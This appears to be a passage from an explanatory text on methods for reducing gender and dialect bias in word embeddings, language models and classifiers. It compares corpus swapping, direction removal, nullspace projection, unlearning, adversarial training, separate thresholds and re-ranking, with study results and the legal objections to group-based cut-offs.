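Few developers can do without pretraining, so most have to correct the bias some other way. Bias can enter or grow in the corpus, the embedding, the task data, the training procedure and the cut-off for the final decision, and researchers have proposed corrections for each. An early correction could in principle protect every system built on an embedding, while a late one acts directly on the outcome but developers have to repeat it for each system.

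### The corpus

A common way to correct a corpus is to add a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "He is a nurse" is added alongside "She is a nurse". "Nurse" then appears equally often with "she" and "he". But it still appears near "receptionist" and "caregiver" as often as before, because the swap changes only gendered words. First names also keep appearing near the same words, unless the developer swaps them too. After the corpus is corrected, the embedding needs further training, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

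Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, compared this correction with two others in BERT and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each version to recognise 14 occupations from biographies, seven dominated by women and seven by men. The gap in true positive rate between women and men was 13.2 percentage points for the BERT model trained on a swapped corpus and 13.5 for the ordinary one. For ALBERT, the gaps were 14.2 and 13.8 points respectively. The margins of error were 2 to 3 points, so training on the swapped corpus made no detectable difference to the gap.

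The associations had not disappeared from the vectors either. Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier on gendered words such as "mother" and "father", then used it to predict the stereotypical gender of words such as "nurse" and "engineer". Its accuracy was 78% with the original BERT and 75% with the corrected version. With ALBERT, correction lowered the accuracy more, from 83% to 63%, but did not narrow the gap between women and men.

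### Neutralise and equalise

Correcting a finished embedding needs no retraining. The best-known procedure, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction g, a vector of length 1, from pairs such as "she" and "he".
2. Neutralise. For every word that ought to be neutral, subtract the part of its vector w that lies along g, and rescale the rest to length 1: w′ = [w − (w · g) g] / ‖w − (w · g) g‖
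3. Equalise. For each gendered pair, average the two vectors and subtract the part along g. Call the result ν. The two words become ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g, so they now differ only in gender, and by equal amounts in opposite directions.

In the invented embedding from the first section, scaled to length 1, "she" is at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). Suppose g is (1, 0). Neutralising "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The average of "she" and "he" is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and √(1 − 0.49) is 0.71. "She" moves to (0.71, 0.7) and "he" to (−0.71, 0.7). The cosine of "nurse" with "she" falls from 0.96 to 0.7, and its cosine with "he" rises from 0.28 to 0.7.

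Somebody has to decide which words, such as "queen", should keep their gender when correcting an embedding. Equalising also removes some useful differences. For example, "grandfather" can be used as a verb, but "grandmother" can't. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version with adjustable strength.

In the Google News embedding, the correction removed "receptionist" from the five occupations that lean most towards "softball" rather than "football". "Bookkeeper", which also lay near the female end of the original scale, stayed among the five.

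### What one direction leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender association remains in word vectors after correction. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with "she" before the correction and the 500 most strongly associated with "he", excluding words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted the corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender association of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the uncorrected vectors.

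In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the correction. For GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from the start to concentrate gender in one coordinate, accuracy was 85.6% in the first test and 96.5% in the second.

The percentages overstate the prejudice that remains, because the words at the female end included some that relate to women by their meaning, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", and no sensible correction would separate these. But occupations showed the same pattern. The more an occupation had leaned towards men before the correction, the more formerly male-leaning words it still had among its nearest neighbours. The correlation was 0.75 before the correction and 0.61 after it.

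The arithmetic explains why so much survives. If two words of length 1 have components a and b along g, removing g changes their cosine to

cos(u′, v′) = [cos(u, v) − a × b] / √[(1 − a²) × (1 − b²)]

The average occupation word has a component of about 0.08 along the gender direction. Removing this component from two such words lowers their cosine only from 0.500 to 0.497. Even with components of 0.3 each, the cosine falls only to 0.45. After the removal, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "teacher", so its old gender association can be inferred from its neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn from such neighbours to prefer men, although they did not test one.

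Contextual embeddings behave similarly. Sent-debias removes a gender direction from the vectors of models such as BERT. Afterwards, Tokpo and colleagues' classifier still predicted the stereotypical gender correctly 76% of the time, but its probabilities were on average only 2 percentage points from 50%, down from 20. A later layer can restore this weakened signal by giving it a larger weight.

Correcting the embeddings narrowed the gender gap in Prost and colleagues' occupation classifier only when it merged the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "he". The standard correction widened the gap from 9.1 to 11.9 points. Removing the gender direction from every word, pronouns included, still left a gap of 10.3, probably because "she" and "he" also differ in other coordinates. Merging the pairs without removing the direction reduced the gap to 8.0, and doing both reduced it to 6.9. Deleting the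 same words from the biographies reduced it to 7.0, but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the combined correction.

### Removing more directions

If gender is spread over many directions, one can find and remove them one at a time. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats the process on the resulting vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

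On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. After ten learned directions were removed, a linear classifier was right 54% of the time, compared with 81% after removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "she" and "he". After the full 35 rounds, the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also failed, but a small neural network was still right 85% of the time because it can combine coordinates in ways that a linear classifier cannot. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes using neural networks in each round to find the information that linear classifiers miss.

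Which directions are removed may matter more than how many. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing a single well-chosen direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of removal, and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. However, the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores.

Hiding gender from linear classifiers is useful because the last step of many systems is linear. When *Null It Out* applied its method to biographies, the gender gap in true positive rate roughly halved with both fastText and BERT vectors, while accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. The paper used the biographies' own gender labels to find the gender directions, so this was a correction for one task and not a general repair of the embedding.

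The correction lowers accuracy more when group and outcome are more closely linked. The same team classified tweets as happy or sad and varied how many of the happy ones were in African-American English. With an even mix, the correction reduced the TPR gap between dialects from 19 to 16 points and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in that dialect, the gap fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. If the test tweets had the same mix, guessing from dialect alone would have been right 80% of the time, so much of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut the correction was meant to block.

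### The task data

Developers can also remove gender indicators from the task data, or add a gender-swapped copy of each text with the same label. Swapping teaches the classifier that "she" and "he" make no difference to the answer. It closed nearly all of the gap in pronoun resolution, where the test directly measures the link between a pronoun and a job.

The gain was small for biographies, which contain many other clues. In the trial by Tokpo and colleagues, swapping the task data reduced BERT's gap from 13.5 to 12.2 points, and also swapping the corpus reduced it to 11.6, the smallest gap of any BERT version. Even this reduction is within the margins of error.

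In a counterfactual test in the same trial, the average shift in the prediction fell from 5.1 points to 0.8 with swapped task data, and to 0.7 with Sent-debias alone. But with Sent-debias the gap in true positive rate (TPR) was still 13.2 points, almost as large as before. An auditor who ran only the counterfactual test would have approved the system, even though proxies remained in the rest of the text.

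Results were better for toxic comment detection. The difference in false positive rates between comments about women and about men fell from 11.8 points to 6.5 with swapped task data, and to 3.8 when BERT was also trained on a swapped corpus. The combination lowered accuracy by about half a point for comments about women and two points for comments about men.

A small gap can also mean that the classifier is inaccurate. The smallest TPR gap on toxic comments, 1.1 points, came from an ALBERT model with Sent-debias and scrubbed data. Its accuracy on comments about women averaged 68%, compared with 89% for the uncorrected model.

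### Unlearning stereotypes in language models

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, corrected three language models from 2024 before using them on tables of personal data. They asked the models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" or "men" as the answer. They then trained the models further to make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely, with a penalty for any difference between the two probabilities. In Llama 3.1, the average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 78% to 53%. Without the penalty, Gemma 2 switched from strongly favouring the stereotyped answer to giving it a probability of zero.

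The researchers then turned each row of a table into a sentence and fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income above $50,000, or creditworthiness. On the employment and income data, the difference in positive predictions between women and men narrowed in all six comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points. For income, it had started at over 30 points. Accuracy hardly changed. The sentences stated each person's sex, and the labels reflected real differences in income, so the training data was a much stronger source of the gap than the models' stereotypes about loans.

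The credit data, the smallest of the three sets, gave mixed results. The difference fell from 13.8 to 7.0 points with Phi-3 and from 10.7 to 7.8 with Gemma 2, while accuracy dropped by about 3 points. With Llama 3.1, the difference rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

Arzaghi and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.019). The test counts how often the gap shrank, which was in eight of nine comparisons, but does not measure by how much. The nine comparisons are not independent, because they share three models and three datasets.

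The best result came from correcting the model and the task data together. Arzaghi and colleagues froze the language models and trained a logistic regression on their vectors. On the employment data, the difference in positive predictions was between 7.1 and 8.4 points before correction. Correcting only the model, by unlearning, reduced it to between 5.4 and 7.1 points, and correcting only the task data, by swapping gender, reduced it to between 6.1 and 8.0. Doing both reduced it to about 1.5 points with all three models, and accuracy rose slightly. On the income data, the same combination reduced the difference by at most 1.4 points. The benefit may therefore depend on the dataset, but the employment result shows that a weak correction to the embedding can help when the task data are also corrected.

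### The training objective

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change what the training rewards. Adversarial training, which the sections on clinical notes and recruitment described, rewards a model for hiding gender from a second network. Another method adds a penalty for relying on particular words:

training loss = task error + α × sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the text

Here φ(w) is the change in the prediction when word w is deleted, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A hate-speech filter trained this way can still rely on the word "Muslim" in its predictions, but only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Neither method corrects the labels, and the penalty applies only to listed words.

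Correcting each task separately can require demographic data about users, which many developers do not have. Jin and colleagues therefore tested whether a correction made once, in an earlier round of fine-tuning, still works after someone else fine-tunes the model for a new task without correcting it again.

The effect of correcting a model partly survived later fine-tuning. In a hate speech experiment, RoBERTa was corrected on posts from one forum and then fine-tuned on posts from another. Bias was measured by adding up how far the false positive rate for each of 25 group names lay from the overall rate. This total fell from 20.0 to 12.2 without loss of accuracy. But the same two rounds of training without any correction gave 14.0, so most of the improvement came from the additional data. Correcting the model directly on the final task gave 4.2 but lowered F1 from 49.6 to 43.4.

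On tweets in African-American English, the earlier correction worked better than the direct one. Jin and colleagues treated all of these tweets as harmless. The ordinary filter passed 78.8% of them, a directly corrected filter 77.5%, and a filter corrected beforehand on other data 81.2%. In pronoun resolution, the earlier correction persisted but only partly offset the harm done by the additional round of training. The gap on WinoBias was 8.0 points for a model without that round, 10.5 after an uncorrected round on biographies, and 9.3 after a corrected one.

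Several teams tested corrections on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. The teams averaged the gaps in different ways and used different occupations, so the table is only reliable for comparing the two gaps within a row.

| Correction | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed from neutral words (Prost and colleagues) | 9.1 | 11.9 | −1.1 |
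| Direction removed from all words, pairs merged (Prost and colleagues) | 9.1 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| Many directions removed, fastText (*Null It Out*) | 18.4 | 8.9 | −5.1 |
| Many directions removed, BERT (*Null It Out*) | 18.4 | 9.5 | −5.7 |
| Sent-debias, BERT (Tokpo and colleagues) | 13.5 | 13.2 | −0.1 or less |
| Gender-swapped task data, BERT (Tokpo and colleagues) | 13.5 | 12.2 | −0.1 |
| Adversarial training in an earlier round (Jin and colleagues) | 12.6 | 12.0 | +0.1 |
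| Adversarial training on the task itself (Jin and colleagues) | 13.8 | 9.6 | −0.5 |

For the earlier round, the baseline of 12.6 comes from a model trained for the same two rounds without a correction. The difference of 0.6 is about as large as the variation between runs.

The largest reductions in the gap came from removing many directions and from adversarial training on the task itself. Both methods used the gender labels of the biographies, so they could target whatever signs of gender mattered for this task. Corrections made without knowledge of the task mostly did little, and one widened the gap. The exception is the version by Prost and colleagues that merged pairs such as "she" and "he", which has much the same effect as scrubbing. Sent-debias left the pattern of gaps that Steed and colleagues measured almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96, even at 50 times its normal strength.

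### Thresholds and re-ranking

The last place to intervene is the cut-off. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equality of opportunity, showed how to achieve it by setting a separate cut-off for each group without changing the model.

Suppose that qualified applicants in group A score 0.70 on average and unqualified ones 0.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. Group B's scores would be distributed the same way, but an embedding lowers each of them by 0.05. With a single cut-off of 0.70, the system selects 50% of qualified applicants in group A but only 31% in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.65 fully corrects for the shift, so that the system selects 50% of qualified applicants and 2.3% of unqualified ones in both groups.

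Setting a separate cut-off for group B cannot restore information lost in the embedding. Suppose the embedding does not capture some merits of people in group B, so that qualified people there score 0.65 on average, while unqualified people still average 0.50. A cut-off of 0.65 for group B equalises the true positive rate at 50%, but it also admits 6.7% of the group's unqualified people. Equalising the false positive rate as well would require worse decisions for group A, because the scores do not allow better ones for group B.

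Separate thresholds also leave the order within each group unchanged. If the software ranks a woman too low because she mentions netball, she stays below the women it wrongly placed ahead of her. To choose the thresholds, a developer has to know each person's group and have reliable labels for who is qualified. If the labels come from recruiters who overlooked good candidates, the thresholds equalise a rate calculated from incorrect labels.

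The equivalent for search results and shortlists is re-ranking. One rule requires group B to make up at least 40% of every leading part of the list, rounded down to whole people. Suppose the best candidates from group A score 0.80, 0.78, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.74, and the best two from group B score 0.73 and 0.72. By score alone, the top five all come from group A. Under the rule, the first three places must include at least one person from group B and the first five at least two, so the list becomes 0.80, 0.78, 0.73, 0.77, 0.72, and the candidates with 0.75 and 0.74 drop out.

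Re-ranking needs no data on who is qualified, so it works even for zero-shot search. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a group that the embedding scores too low from one with fewer suitable candidates in the pool. If the embedding lowers one group's scores by 0.01 in tests with swapped names, adding 0.01 back is a more precise remedy than giving that group a fixed share of the results.

### The objection to using the protected attribute

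Separate thresholds and re-ranking openly treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In American employment law, that looks like disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is unclear whether software that ranks résumés always counts as such a test, but an employer who used separate cut-offs would take a considerable risk.

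The law allows earlier corrections more readily than later ones. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had broken the law by discarding the exam results, but added that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair chance. Choosing a less biased embedding or correcting the training data fits that description more easily than changing the results afterwards. European law is somewhat more permissive. The Court of Justice rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but accepted a preference in *Marschall* (1997) because the rule still required the employer to assess each candidate individually.

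The moral objection to separate thresholds is that people deserve to be judged on their own merits, so a man who scores 0.68 has a fair complaint if a woman gets the interview with 0.66. Defenders reply that a score is only evidence of merit. If the embedding takes 0.05 off every woman's score, her 0.66 represents better qualifications than his 0.68, and a single cut-off treats them unequally. They can add that adversarial training and the removal of gender directions, though less conspicuous, also depend on knowing which people or words are female and also change who passes, even though neither applies a gender-based rule at the moment of decision.

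This reply works only if the lower scores are an error. If a score of 0.66 means the same chance of success for a woman as for a man, a lower cut-off for women does hold the two to different standards, and its defenders need another argument, such as making up for past exclusion. Evidence of error would have to come from job performance, which employers can observe only for the applicants they hired, not for those the software rejected.
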